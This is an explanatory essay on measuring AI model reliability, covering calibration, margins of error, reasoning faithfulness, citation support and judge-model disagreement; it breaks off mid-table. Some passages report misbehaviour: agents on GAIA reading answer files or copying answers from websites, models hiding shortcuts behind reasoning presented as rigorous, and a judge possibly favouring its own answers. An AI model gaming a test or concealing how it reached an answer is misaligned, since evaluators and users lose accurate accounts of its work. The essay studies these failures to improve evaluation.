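Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* currently reports accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87 across 15 agents. The newest models tested are all more accurate than their predecessors, and reliability improved slightly on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors.

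Results differed across the four dimensions. Most agents handle tool failures well, and eight of the 15 score 1.00. Rewording the instructions lowers performance more, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Agents tend to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Recent models break fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation.

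Consistency should be reported alongside accuracy because an agent can score well on consistency by failing the same tasks every time. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds on only 16.7% of tasks, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 is the fifth highest, largely for this reason. All-runs success avoids this problem because consistent failure doesn't raise the score.

How far reliability appears to lag accuracy also depends on the scale. The lowest robustness score of any agent is 0.84, so a third of the overall score had little room to rise, while accuracy had plenty. In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in three years. They don't expect that, because they think the step from 90%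 to 99% is about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. Two years of data can't confirm that judgement.

They also answer the objection that models will become reliable once they are accurate enough. An agent with 100% accuracy is trivially consistent, but they estimate that for agents acting alone in high-stakes work, unpredictable errors stop mattering only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. No agent on the tracker scores much above 80%.

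Publishing the formulas has already helped readers find a flaw. Four readers of the preprint independently noticed that its version of outcome consistency gave zero to any task on which the attempts disagreed at all, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. The post on the preprint gave a range of 30% to 75% for this metric. The tracker's corrected figures run from 0.55 to 0.87, but the difference isn't evidence of progress. With only five attempts, chance agreement can also inflate the score. An agent that succeeded at random half the time should score zero but would average 0.2.

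### Confidence that matches results

A user with one answer in front of them can't see how the other runs would have gone, but they can ask the model how sure it is. A model is calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Evaluators sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. They then average the differences, giving more weight to fuller bins:

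calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Two other measures often accompany calibration error. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Lower is better for calibration error and the Brier score, and higher is better for AUROC.

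The table compares four hypothetical models that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. Only two of them vary their confidence. Both give higher confidence to a group of 80 answers, of which 76 are right, and lower confidence to the other 20, of which 4 are right.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every answer | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 95% on 80 answers, 20% on 20 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.875 |
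| 100% on 80 answers, 70% on 20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.875 |
| 100% on every answer | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, want every benchmark result to include a calibration score and every major leaderboard to add a calibration column. They reviewed the technical reports for recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of these reports includes calibration, although the earlier GPT-4 report did. They describe the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

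Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that poor calibration does harm, because people rely more on answers that sound confident, and when several models work in a chain, one model's confident mistake passes into the next model's work. They also argue that calibration is easy to report, since it needs only a confidence figure and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer, and most benchmarks can already supply both. They add that later training makes calibration worse while developers pay attention only to accuracy. Hard questions can expose the problem. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) describes leading models as systematically overconfident on that test.

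Readers could still easily misread a calibration column. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense open with two models that are both right 90% of the time, and prefer the one whose errors stand out from its correct answers. That is a preference for better discrimination, meaning confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, rather than better calibration. A model that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time has no calibration error, but its confidence scores don't help a user choose which answers to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge that a model can lower its calibration error by always stating its overall accuracy, and note that the Brier score resists this trick. They also consider AUROC less useful in practice. It seems at least as useful for a user with time to check ten answers out of a hundred, because it reflects whether the least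 confident answers are the most likely to be wrong.

In the Princeton results, calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, scores 0.80 for calibration but only 0.54 for discrimination. Guessing would give 0.5, so the agent's stated confidence is almost no help in telling which tasks it got right.

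Calibration figures also depend on how confidence is measured. Evaluators can use the probability the model assigned to its words, have it state a percentage, or interpret its hedging, and the same model can be well calibrated by one method and badly calibrated by another. Evaluators who publish calibration figures have to state which method they used. Researchers haven't agreed on how to define confidence or correctness for long answers with many acceptable versions. Errors in the answer key also distort calibration figures. Rabanser and colleagues found better calibration on the 26 sound τ-bench tasks than on all 50, because a faulty key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident.

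### Objections to a combined reliability score

A reviewer on PREreview, a site that publishes reviews of preprints, recommended the Princeton paper for acceptance but criticised it for combining its metrics with equal weights, which don't reflect any particular user's priorities. A bank, for example, would care far more about harmful errors than about uneven running costs, and the paper doesn't explain how to choose other weights. The reviewer also pointed out that both benchmarks are general-purpose, that models' self-reported confidence varies with the wording of the request, and that the severity ratings depend on a judge model of unknown reliability. Rabanser and colleagues list several of these limits and advise users to look at the individual metrics that matter to them.

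The reviewer asked whether the twelve metrics overlap, in which case an average would count the same property twice. The tracker's figures suggest that predictability, one of the three dimensions in the average, overlaps heavily with accuracy. Across the 15 agents, accuracy correlates at about 0.93 with predictability and 0.54 with consistency. Some of the correlation with predictability follows from the formula. The predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, so an agent that always claims complete certainty gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues call their metrics independent of raw accuracy, which is too strong a claim for predictability.

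The overall reliability score therefore ranks agents much as accuracy does, with a correlation of about 0.92. Consistency adds more information beyond accuracy. Benchmark designers who can add only one measure from this framework would do better to run each question several times and publish all-runs success than to publish the overall score. Even that multiplies the cost of testing by the number of runs, and the full protocol costs even more. The Princeton team carried out about 500 benchmark runs for the preprint.

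### The sampling error of a score

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its designers could have asked, and a different sample would have produced a slightly different score. For accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

A model that scores 80% on 500 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, which gives a range of 76.5% to 83.5%. If the benchmark's designers drew many sets of 500 questions in the same way and calculated the range for each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the model's true accuracy on questions of that kind.

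| Questions | Margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 26 (the τ-bench tasks in the Princeton study) | ±15.4 points |
| 165 (GAIA) | ±6.1 points |
| 500 | ±3.5 points |
| 4,326 (SimpleQA) | ±1.2 points |

Halving a score's margin of error takes four times as many questions, and related questions reduce it less than the same number of independent ones. Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts but only 136 families of related prompts, so the best family score, 92.4%, has a margin of about 4.5 points.

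Repeated runs can't replace more questions. If the two models with 90% accuracy from the earlier example each answer 500 questions, both have a margin of error of 2.6 points after one run. After eight runs, the margin for the model with random failures shrinks to 0.9 points because repetition averages out the random variation. The margin for the model with fixed failures stays at 2.6 because its results are the same every time, so all the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

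Most readers want to compare models, and the margin on each score is only a rough guide to whether one model is better. Suppose one model gets 83% on 500 questions and another gets 80%. If they answered separate sets of questions, the margin on the three-point difference would be about 4.8 points, and the lead could easily be luck. If they answered the same questions, only those that one model got right and the other got wrong affect the difference. With 25 such questions, split 20 to 5, the margin is 1.9 points and the lead is probably real. With 75, split 45 to 30, the margin is 3.4 points and the lead may not be real. Readers can work this out only if the benchmark publishes results for each question.

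Scale AI accounts for margins of error when it ranks models on Humanity's Last Exam. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose 95% range lies entirely above its own, so models that the test can't separate share a rank. The rule is cautious. With 500 questions and scores near 80%, two models would need to be about seven points apart to get different ranks, although a five-point gap would be convincing evidence of a difference even if the models had answered separate sets of questions. Still, giving models the same rank too often seems a less serious error than declaring a winner based on a half-point lead.

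An error bar covers only sampling variation, not the effects of a faulty answer key or of questions the model saw in training. Either problem can change a score by more than the margin of error.

### Repeating an unsupported answer

Suppose the model in the Forth Bridge example is asked the question eight times. Each time it answers 1890, reports 99% confidence and cites the page that doesn't give the opening date. It is correct on every run, and its confidence is justified. If it did the same on thousands of questions, its score would also have a very small margin of error. But a reader who followed any of the citations would still find no support for the answer.

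The Princeton team found a similar problem when it audited the software that runs the agents on GAIA. Agents could open a folder containing the correct answers, and file names revealed which benchmark they were taking. In many cases an agent had gone straight to a website that hosts a copy of the answers. The team removed the answers from the files, hid the benchmark's name and blocked the common sites. Without the audit, an agent that copied the answer on every attempt would have scored well for outcome consistency, and any high confidence it reported would have been justified. It would also have scored well on the two metrics that compare an agent's actions across attempts if it took the same route to the answers each time.

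## How often correct answers rest on unfaithful or unsupported reasoning

Repeated runs and calibration don't reveal whether a correct answer rests on unfaithful or unsupported reasoning. How much that matters depends on how common such answers are, which is the first point on which the four views disagree. Reporting a faithfulness rate alongside accuracy would add little if nearly every correct answer were faithful. It would also add little if the unfaithful share of correct answers were about the same for every model, because the most accurate model would then also give the most answers that are both correct and faithful.

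### Two estimates of the unfaithful share

Shen and colleagues had experts sort 1,183 answers into the four-cell table. They found unfaithful reasoning behind 23% of correct answers and 52% of wrong ones, or 33% of all answers. Correctness was therefore linked to faithfulness, but only weakly. The correlation works out at about 0.29, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one.

A link that weak is a poor guide for choosing between models. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B got 88.6% right and Llama 3.1 8B got 75.3%, yet 26% of Qwen's reasoning was unfaithful, compared with 22% of Llama's. With only about 74 answers per model and subject on average, that four-point difference could easily be chance, but Qwen's 13-point lead in accuracy brought no visible gain in faithfulness. More reassuringly, across all subjects the two strongest models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the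 most answers that were both correct and faithful.

The rate also depended heavily on the questions. In logic, unfaithful reasoning rose from 18% on easy questions to 38% on hard ones. In biology, it was 20% on familiar kinds of questions and 74% on unfamiliar ones. A rate measured on one benchmark therefore may not hold on another. The 23% is also weak evidence about today's leading models, because all four models in the study were small or cheap models from 2024 and 2025.

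Dahiya and Saini found a much higher figure for questions about charts. In *Beyond Answer Correctness*, they tested a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, on 200 items from the ChartQA-Pro benchmark. The model got nearly all the answers right, but 87.1% of its correct responses contained claims that the chart didn't support. They call this percentage the "faithfulness gap", although it is a share of correct answers rather than a difference between two rates.

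An explanation fails their test if even one claim lacks support, so a long explanation can fail even when most of it is sound. The experts in the study by Shen and colleagues instead judged whether the reasoning as a whole led to the answer, so the gap between 23% and 87.1% doesn't mean that reasoning on chart questions is four times worse.

The 87.1% also describes a single model before Dahiya and Saini trained it to be more faithful. After training, 35.7% of correct answers still came with an unsupported claim. The share can therefore differ greatly between two versions of one model, which is a reason not to treat it as roughly constant and ignore it.

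### Right answers after an unfaithful step

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) checked written reasoning against documents one step at a time. Ten models answered questions from four datasets, two that require linking facts across Wikipedia passages and two from logical reasoning exams. A step is unfaithful if it contradicts the supplied text, makes something up or draws a conclusion that the text doesn't justify. In the Forth Bridge reply, the step about eight years of work would count as unfaithful. This test applies source faithfulness to reasoning steps, and Pham and colleagues distinguish it from reasoning faithfulness.

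Human annotators labelled 2,044 steps from 437 traces, each the written reasoning for one answer. Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The rate was similar for the exam questions (47.3%) and the Wikipedia questions (51.6%).

This percentage and the 87.1% for charts measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that reasoning over text is better supported. Dahiya and Saini measured the share of correct answers that had unsupported claims, whereas Pham and colleagues measured the share of faulty traces that reached correct answers. Neither percentage can be calculated from the other without knowing how many traces were faulty. The table shows two invented sets of 100 traces. In both, half of the faulty traces and 90% of the sound ones reach the right answer.

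| | Few faulty traces | Many faulty traces |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with an unfaithful step | 20 | 80 |
| Correct answers among them | 10 | 40 |
| Traces with no unfaithful step | 80 | 20 |
| Correct answers among them | 72 | 18 |
| Unfaithful share of correct answers | 12% | 69% |

A result of 50% on the measure that Pham and colleagues use is therefore compatible with almost any unfaithful share of correct answers.

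Their traces aren't typical either. Three judge models labelled a pool of 160,000 traces, and Pham and colleagues drew the test set from those that received conflicting labels, to keep the benchmark difficult. Faults in such traces are probably subtler than usual and may therefore be less likely to lead to a wrong answer. Overall scores on the four datasets ranged from 60% to 71%, with credit for partial matches, so an unfaithful step probably does make a wrong answer more likely.

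### Inserting flawed reasoning

Han and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning drives its answer. Their benchmark, RFEval, has 7,186 questions across seven tasks, including coding, mathematics, logic, legal decisions and judging whether a research paper should be accepted. For each question, OpenAI's o3 model wrote a plausible argument with a subtle flaw that leads to a particular wrong answer. GPT-5 screened the arguments, and human reviewers checked a sample of 70.

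Each model first answers the question normally. Han and colleagues then run it again with the flawed argument placed just after the marker that opens the model's reasoning, so that the model carries on as if it had written the argument itself. The result counts as faithful only if it meets three conditions:

- In the normal run, the reasoning, any explanation and the answer all support the same conclusion, or the model explains why it changed course.
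- In the second run, the same holds when the inserted argument counts as part of the reasoning.
- The insertion makes a difference, meaning that the model's new reasoning or its new answer reaches a different conclusion from the one in the normal run.

In the Forth Bridge example, suppose the inserted argument leads to 1892 instead of the model's usual 1890.

| What the model does next | Consistent | Insertion made a difference | Verdict |
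|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons on to 1892 and answers 1892 | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Reasons on to 1892 but answers 1890 without comment | No | Yes | Unfaithful |
| Switches to 1890 without comment and answers 1890 | No | No | Unfaithful |
| Points out the error, reasons to 1890 and answers 1890 | Yes | No | Unfaithful |

In the last row, the model does what most users would want by noticing a planted error and explaining it, but it fails under the published formula because neither the conclusion of its reasoning nor its answer changes. Han and colleagues report that inconsistency caused more failures than lack of influence, so this case probably doesn't account for most of the failures, though it may inflate the total.

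Han and colleagues found that 49.7% of the outputs they evaluated from 12 open models were unfaithful. Faithfulness ranged from 73% for Qwen3-32B to 26% for Magistral-Small. Model size did not reliably predict it, and the larger of OpenAI's two open models scored lower than the smaller one. Faithfulness was lowest in coding (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest in legal decisions (70%). Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to correct an error to finish a calculation, and often does so without stating the correction, while a legal argument can continue in several defensible ways.

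The 49.7% is a share of all evaluated outputs, not of correct answers. On the three true-or-false tasks, about 42% of outputs were unfaithful. That figure is closer to a share of correct answers, because almost all the questions kept for those tasks were ones the model got right in the normal run. Han and colleagues drop any question on which the model already agreed with the inserted argument, which always leads to a wrong answer.

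But the 49.7% rate comes from runs in which the researchers planted an argument in the model's reasoning. Ordinary users don't do that, so they wouldn't encounter inconsistency at that rate, and Han and colleagues found it comparatively rare in normal runs. The test is still relevant to these users because models also make mistakes on their own. If a model makes a mistake in its reasoning, then gives the right answer without acknowledging it, the reader sees an argument for 1892 above the answer 1890. RFEval shows that many open models do this when a mistake occurs, but not how often such mistakes occur. The main result also doesn't cover the leading commercial models, because their developers generally prevent outsiders from editing the reasoning.

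Han and colleagues also tested whether accuracy rates predict faithfulness rates across combinations of model and task. After they removed the average differences between models and between tasks, the correlation was 0.09 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.31). This doesn't show a link, though a modest one remains possible and a strong one is unlikely. Even at a correlation of 0.31, accuracy would account for only about a tenth of the remaining variation in faithfulness.

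There are two reasons not to rely heavily on this result. A model that faithfully follows a planted error gets the answer wrong, as in the first row of the table, so the design makes a positive link between accuracy and faithfulness harder to find. The adjustment also removes the comparison a buyer cares about most, which is whether the more accurate of two models also tends to be more faithful. Han and colleagues saw a shallow trend before the adjustment, but twelve models are too few to settle whether it is real.

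### Unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without inserting anything into the prompts to cause it. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", checked that exactly one answer in each pair should be yes, and asked models each question ten times.

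One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no and gave a sound argument: India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. Asked the reverse, it should have used the same argument to answer yes, but it claimed that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents and answered no again. In a larger run, it answered no 198 times out of 200 to the first question and 126 times out of 200 to the second.

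Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model did at least 50 percentage points better on one than on the other, leaned towards yes or no across that whole group of questions, and did worse on the question whose right answer went against that lean. Rates ranged from 0.04% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. When nobody tampers with the reasoning, the rate of this kind of unfaithfulness is far below the 49.7%, and in the best models of early 2025 it was close to zero.

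But a low rate here doesn't mean that nearly all correct answers have faithful reasoning, because the method can detect a problem only when the model gets one question of the pair wrong much more often than the other. A model that recalled both answers and made up the reasoning would pass every time. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore describe passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning. They also acknowledge that some pairs may have another explanation, since different wording could lead the model to recall different facts.

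Their results include one of the more direct comparisons of accuracy with faithfulness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning and the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet had broadly similar accuracy on these questions, but the newer model had four times the rate of unfaithful pairs, 1.84% against 0.45%. Both rates are low enough that the difference would matter little to most users, but it can't be seen in the accuracy scores.

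### Faithfulness, correctness and training

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, avoided the need for a pass mark by measuring unfaithfulness as a proportion. A model writes its reasoning in steps, and a stronger model marks which earlier steps each later step logically needs. The researchers then measure how far the first model's predictions of its own next words depend on those needed steps, and how far they depend on the rest:

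unfaithfulness = dependence on earlier steps that weren't needed ÷ dependence on all earlier steps

The score rises when the answer 1890 should follow from "work began in 1882" and "it lasted eight years", but the model's choice of 1890 also depends on an earlier aside about another bridge. The score is a share of dependence rather than of answers, so it can't be compared with any of the percentages above. For the largest model tested, it was about 18% for whole traces on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

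Liu and colleagues tested five open models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters on two mathematics datasets and one that requires linking facts. They found no consistent relationship between unfaithfulness scores and correctness. When they scored the final answer step in the largest model, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher unfaithfulness score than a right one about 63% of the time on the fact-linking questions. The figure was about 44% on both mathematics sets, and 50% would mean no link. When the scores covered the whole trace, the pattern reversed, with wrong answers more unfaithful in mathematics and less so on the fact-linking questions.

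They did find that a model's final answer step tended to be more unfaithful when the model was more uncertain, meaning that it spread its probabilities more evenly over possible words in that answer. The correlation was positive for every model and dataset, from 0.33 to 0.80. So this faithfulness score may add less to a benchmark that already publishes some measure of uncertainty than to one that publishes only accuracy.

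This measure would probably miss the Forth Bridge reply. It compares kinds of dependence on earlier steps, and an answer that would be 1890 whatever the model wrote first hardly depends on any of them. Correctness could therefore still be related to faithfulness in some other sense, even if this measure shows no link between them.

Training can raise a model's accuracy without making its reasoning more faithful, which is another reason not to use accuracy as a stand-in for faithfulness. Developers often train a model further on its own responses that have correct answers. When Liu and colleagues did this with a 4-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on MATH rose from 75.7% to 78.2%, but its unfaithfulness also rose, from 17.3% to 19.8%. A version of the training that also targeted faithfulness and removed irrelevant steps reached 78.8% accuracy with 18.3% unfaithfulness. On the harder mathematics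 set, selecting responses only for correct answers raised accuracy but did not change unfaithfulness.

Han and colleagues found a larger effect with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model mainly for correct final answers. They used RFEval's faithfulness rate to compare models from two families before and after this stage.

| Model family | Trained on example responses only | With reinforcement learning added |
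|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | 60.1% | 46.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 61.4% | 50.9% |

They attribute the drop to rewards that depend on the answer and its format but not on whether the reasoning is coherent. Both families are small, and two cases are too few to establish a rule. But if training for accuracy can lower faithfulness, a link between the two in one generation of models might not hold in the next.

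### Real references that don't support the claim

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether web search prevents unsupported claims, using 950 questions on law, research, medicine and coding. A separate model wrote two follow-up questions to each, based on the conversation so far. Outside coding, the models being tested had to cite a source for each factual claim. To check individual claims, a judge model fetched the full text of the sources and assessed whether the reference was real and correctly described, and whether it supported the claim.

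A claim can cite a real paper that doesn't support it. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited the paper that introduced the benchmark. According to that paper, SimpleQA questions must have answers that don't change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper exists would have missed the error.

For research questions, Fan, Delsad and colleagues publish the share of claims with a bad reference and the share with either a bad reference or one that doesn't support the claim. Subtracting the first from the second gives the share with a real reference that doesn't support the claim.

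| Model | Bad reference | Real reference, claim unsupported | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Web search removed more than three quarters of GPT-5.2's bad references but barely changed the share of its claims that cited a real reference that didn't support them. For Claude Opus 4.5, search cut bad references by 82% and halved the claims whose references were real but didn't support them.

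The published rates for content failures fell further than this, from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude's rate fell by more percentage points than its rate of bad references did. But the content failure rates include claims whose reference was also bad, so some of the improvement came from fixing the references.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues suggest this happens because many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from their search results. A model could therefore find a suitable paper and cite it without having read the details. They also noticed that Claude cited encyclopaedias more often, while GPT-5.2 cited more papers. Search helped less in law, where GPT-5.2's overall failure rate was slightly higher with search (35.6%) than without it (33.5%).

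*HalluHard* shows how far support can fall short even when accuracy on another test is close to its ceiling. Fan, Delsad and colleagues cite a SimpleQA score of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. Its successor, GPT-5.2, had the same kind of help, yet more than half of its research claims failed the *HalluHard* check. *HalluHard* doesn't grade answers as right or wrong, so it can't show what share of correct answers are unfaithful.

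The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast because SimpleQA asks for one short fact, while the research questions call for long answers, and half of those questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Each rate is based on at most 1,500 claims from 100 conversations. Newer models have replaced both tested models, and a model that can open PDF files might do much better.

### Answers and proofs in mathematics

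Contest mathematics used to provide one of the clearest examples of right answers with bad reasoning. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues described models that reached correct answers to hard problems through steps that didn't follow. The models presented these steps as rigorous, without disclosing the shortcut. When asked about such a step in a separate run, the same model classified it as illogical.

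That finding largely no longer holds for the strongest models, at least in contests. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform from ETH Zurich and the Sofia institute INSAIT that tests models on new mathematics as it appears. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, whose six problems require full proofs. A panel of language models graded the proofs, and the researchers then reviewed every solution by hand. Leading models also score near the maximum on MathArena's easier contests that ask only for a final answer. At this level, models can do almost perfectly on both answers and proofs.

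The best models' results on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad are consistent with this, but weaker models show a gap. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gives five models' scores on the six problems, which appeared after the models' training data ended. A complete proof earned seven points, and a proof missing any essential step earned none. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems. The weaker models never solved Problem 3 in 18 attempts.

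The software used to run a model also made a large difference to its score. GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points out of 42 in its developer's coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, the system the report presents. A benchmark that publishes proof scores should therefore name both the model and the software. These scores come from AutoFyn's developers, although three former Olympiad medallists reviewed the grading.

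*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes another system, built on Nvidia's Nemotron models, whose proofs were marked by the Olympiad's official graders. It scored 30 points, one above the cutoff for a gold medal, but lost more than a quarter of the available points on proofs it had chosen to submit. After the contest deadline, it produced another proof for Problem 6, which received four out of seven points in an unofficial human regrade.

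A valid proof supports its conclusion whether or not the model found the answer that way, so these results are more about whether answers are supported than whether the reasoning is faithful. A separate proof score adds little when comparing leading models that now score close to 100% on both answers and proofs, and *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that six problems are too few to rank them anyway. For weaker models, a correct final answer remains poor evidence of a complete proof.

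Even the strongest models also claim to have proved statements that are false. MathArena's BrokenArXiv test consists of 87 false claims based on recent research papers, and *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that models frequently claim to have proved such statements. Contests can't reveal this fault because every contest problem has a solution. A mathematician who asks a model to prove a conjecture doesn't know whether it is true, and could waste days on a confident proof of a false one.

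## Whether faithfulness and support can be measured well enough to publish

A faithfulness rate is worth publishing only if it depends more on the model than on the method of checking, and the four views differ on whether today's methods are good enough. People can't check support or reasoning by hand for every answer on a large benchmark, so designers rely on automatic metrics and judge models, which are sometimes wrong.

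### Two metrics that disagree about the same reports

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, compared seven ways of having a language model write up a clinical trial result. In their own method, claim-locked reporting, software sets the finding, its numbers, its direction and how strongly the report may word it, and the model writes only the connecting text. The other six leave more of these choices to the model.

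The researchers scored reports on 30 trials with two metrics, FActScore and SelfCheckGPT. They used FActScore to check each report against the passage of the trial paper that contains the result. SelfCheckGPT generates several outputs and measures how well they agree. Human reviewers, who didn't know which method had produced each report, checked whether it kept or reversed the direction of the result.

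| Method | FActScore | SelfCheckGPT | Reversed the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, then check and rewrite | 0.856 | 0.840 | 10.1% |
| Fixed output format | 0.855 | 0.846 | 11.2% |
| Cite the evidence passage | 0.855 | 0.796 | 5.6% |
| Instruction to be faithful | 0.840 | 0.825 | 8.9% |
| Free-form | 0.835 | 0.831 | 12.0% |
| Template that the model fills in | 0.770 | 0.812 | 14.3% |
| Claim-locked | 0.552 | 0.974 | 0.0% |

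Claim-locked reporting ranks last on FActScore and first on SelfCheckGPT, both by a wide margin. The human check matches SelfCheckGPT's ranking of that method but not of the others. The method that cites the evidence passage ranks last on SelfCheckGPT, although it reversed fewer results than any other method except claim-locked reporting. Claim-locked reporting's high SelfCheckGPT score is also weaker evidence than it appears, because its software inserts the same numbers every time and its reports would agree with one another even if they were all wrong.

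Two reports show what went wrong with FActScore. One trial found a decrease, and a free-form report described an increase. FActScore still gave the report 1.00 because it reused numbers from the passage. In another trial, a measurement rose from 2.77 to 5.76. A claim-locked report gave this result correctly but scored 0.00 because it conveyed the increase through the two numbers, in wording that did not match the passage.

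The result from Fan, Li and colleagues shows that designers can't assume a metric that works on one kind of text will work on another. They were testing their own method on a small sample, and Min and colleagues designed FActScore for biographies, so the result isn't evidence that FActScore fails on biographies.

### What counts as unsupported

In the pilot study *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Vahid Mohammadi gave two models three-part questions on subjects such as visa rules, with reference material that covered only some of the parts. A good response answers the parts that the material covers and makes no claim about the rest. Mohammadi labelled 20 responses by hand for whether they contained an unsupported claim, then scored them with RAGAS, a standard metric for the share of a response's statements that the supplied text supports. RAGAS matched the hand labels on 15 of the 20.

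RAGAS reached 75% agreement by giving all 20 responses less than full marks. Fifteen did contain an unsupported claim and five didn't, so a rule that flagged every response without reading it would have done equally well. RAGAS counted admissions of ignorance, advice, and sums worked out from the supplied figures as unsupported. Mohammadi doesn't consider this a flaw in RAGAS, which measures whether a response stays within its text, but it does make the metric unsuitable for a test in which the right response is often to withhold an answer.

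People also disagree about borderline cases. For *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), 11 annotators, most of them specialists, labelled 660 summaries by ten models. Besides "consistent" and "unwanted", they could label a passage "benign" if it added something unsupported but true or reasonable, and "questionable" if readers might disagree about it. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they reached 0.75 on the two clear labels. Agreement fell to 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category and "benign" was grouped with "consistent".

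Both the rates and the ranking changed depending on which labels counted as hallucinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was 49%, the fourth lowest, when only unwanted additions counted, and 84%, tied for seventh lowest, when questionable and benign ones counted too. The models are old, and both rates are far higher than they would be on ordinary summaries because Bao and colleagues selected summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. But any benchmark has to decide whether true additions count as hallucinations, and readers need to know what its designers decided.

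### Changing the judge

Mohammadi also had two judge models mark the same responses: Claude Haiku 4.5, which was one of the models under test, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table gives the share of covered parts where a model answered from the material but added an unsupported claim.

| Model and instruction | Haiku as judge | Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no special instruction | 25% | 56% |
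| Llama 3.1 8B, no special instruction | 26% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, told to use only the material | 2% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to use only the material | 8% | 19% |

Changing the judge also removed the difference between the two models. Without the special instruction, the share of parts handled correctly was 10 percentage points higher for Haiku than for Llama when Haiku was the judge (95% interval 1 to 19). With Sonnet as the judge, Haiku's share was 2 points lower (−11 to 8), which is no detectable difference. Haiku may have favoured its own answers, or it may have been lenient with both models, and Mohammadi's data aren't enough to tell which.

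Hand labels don't clearly show which judge to trust. On 30 parts of responses from models given the special instruction, Sonnet agreed with Mohammadi on 22 and Haiku on 20. Most disagreements involved answers that made slightly stronger claims than the material, such as a flat "no" where the text says that many job sites prohibit bots. Under an earlier version of the marking rules, which had no category for added claims, Haiku agreed with Mohammadi on 28 of 30 parts. After he introduced the category, agreement on a new sample fell to 18 of 30, and five of the twelve disagreements were his own errors.

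A high agreement figure can therefore mean that the marking rules avoid the hard distinction. The pilot had one labeller, who also wrote the rules, and two judges from the same company, so the size of the shift may differ on other benchmarks. But designers who publish a rate from one judge cannot know that theirs would shift less.

### Rates with different denominators

Two rates from the same scoring method can be calculated over different sets of answers. Gupta and colleagues report these results for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite on their made-up company workspace.

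| What the model could use | Faithfulness | Questions behind that figure | Correctness, all 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
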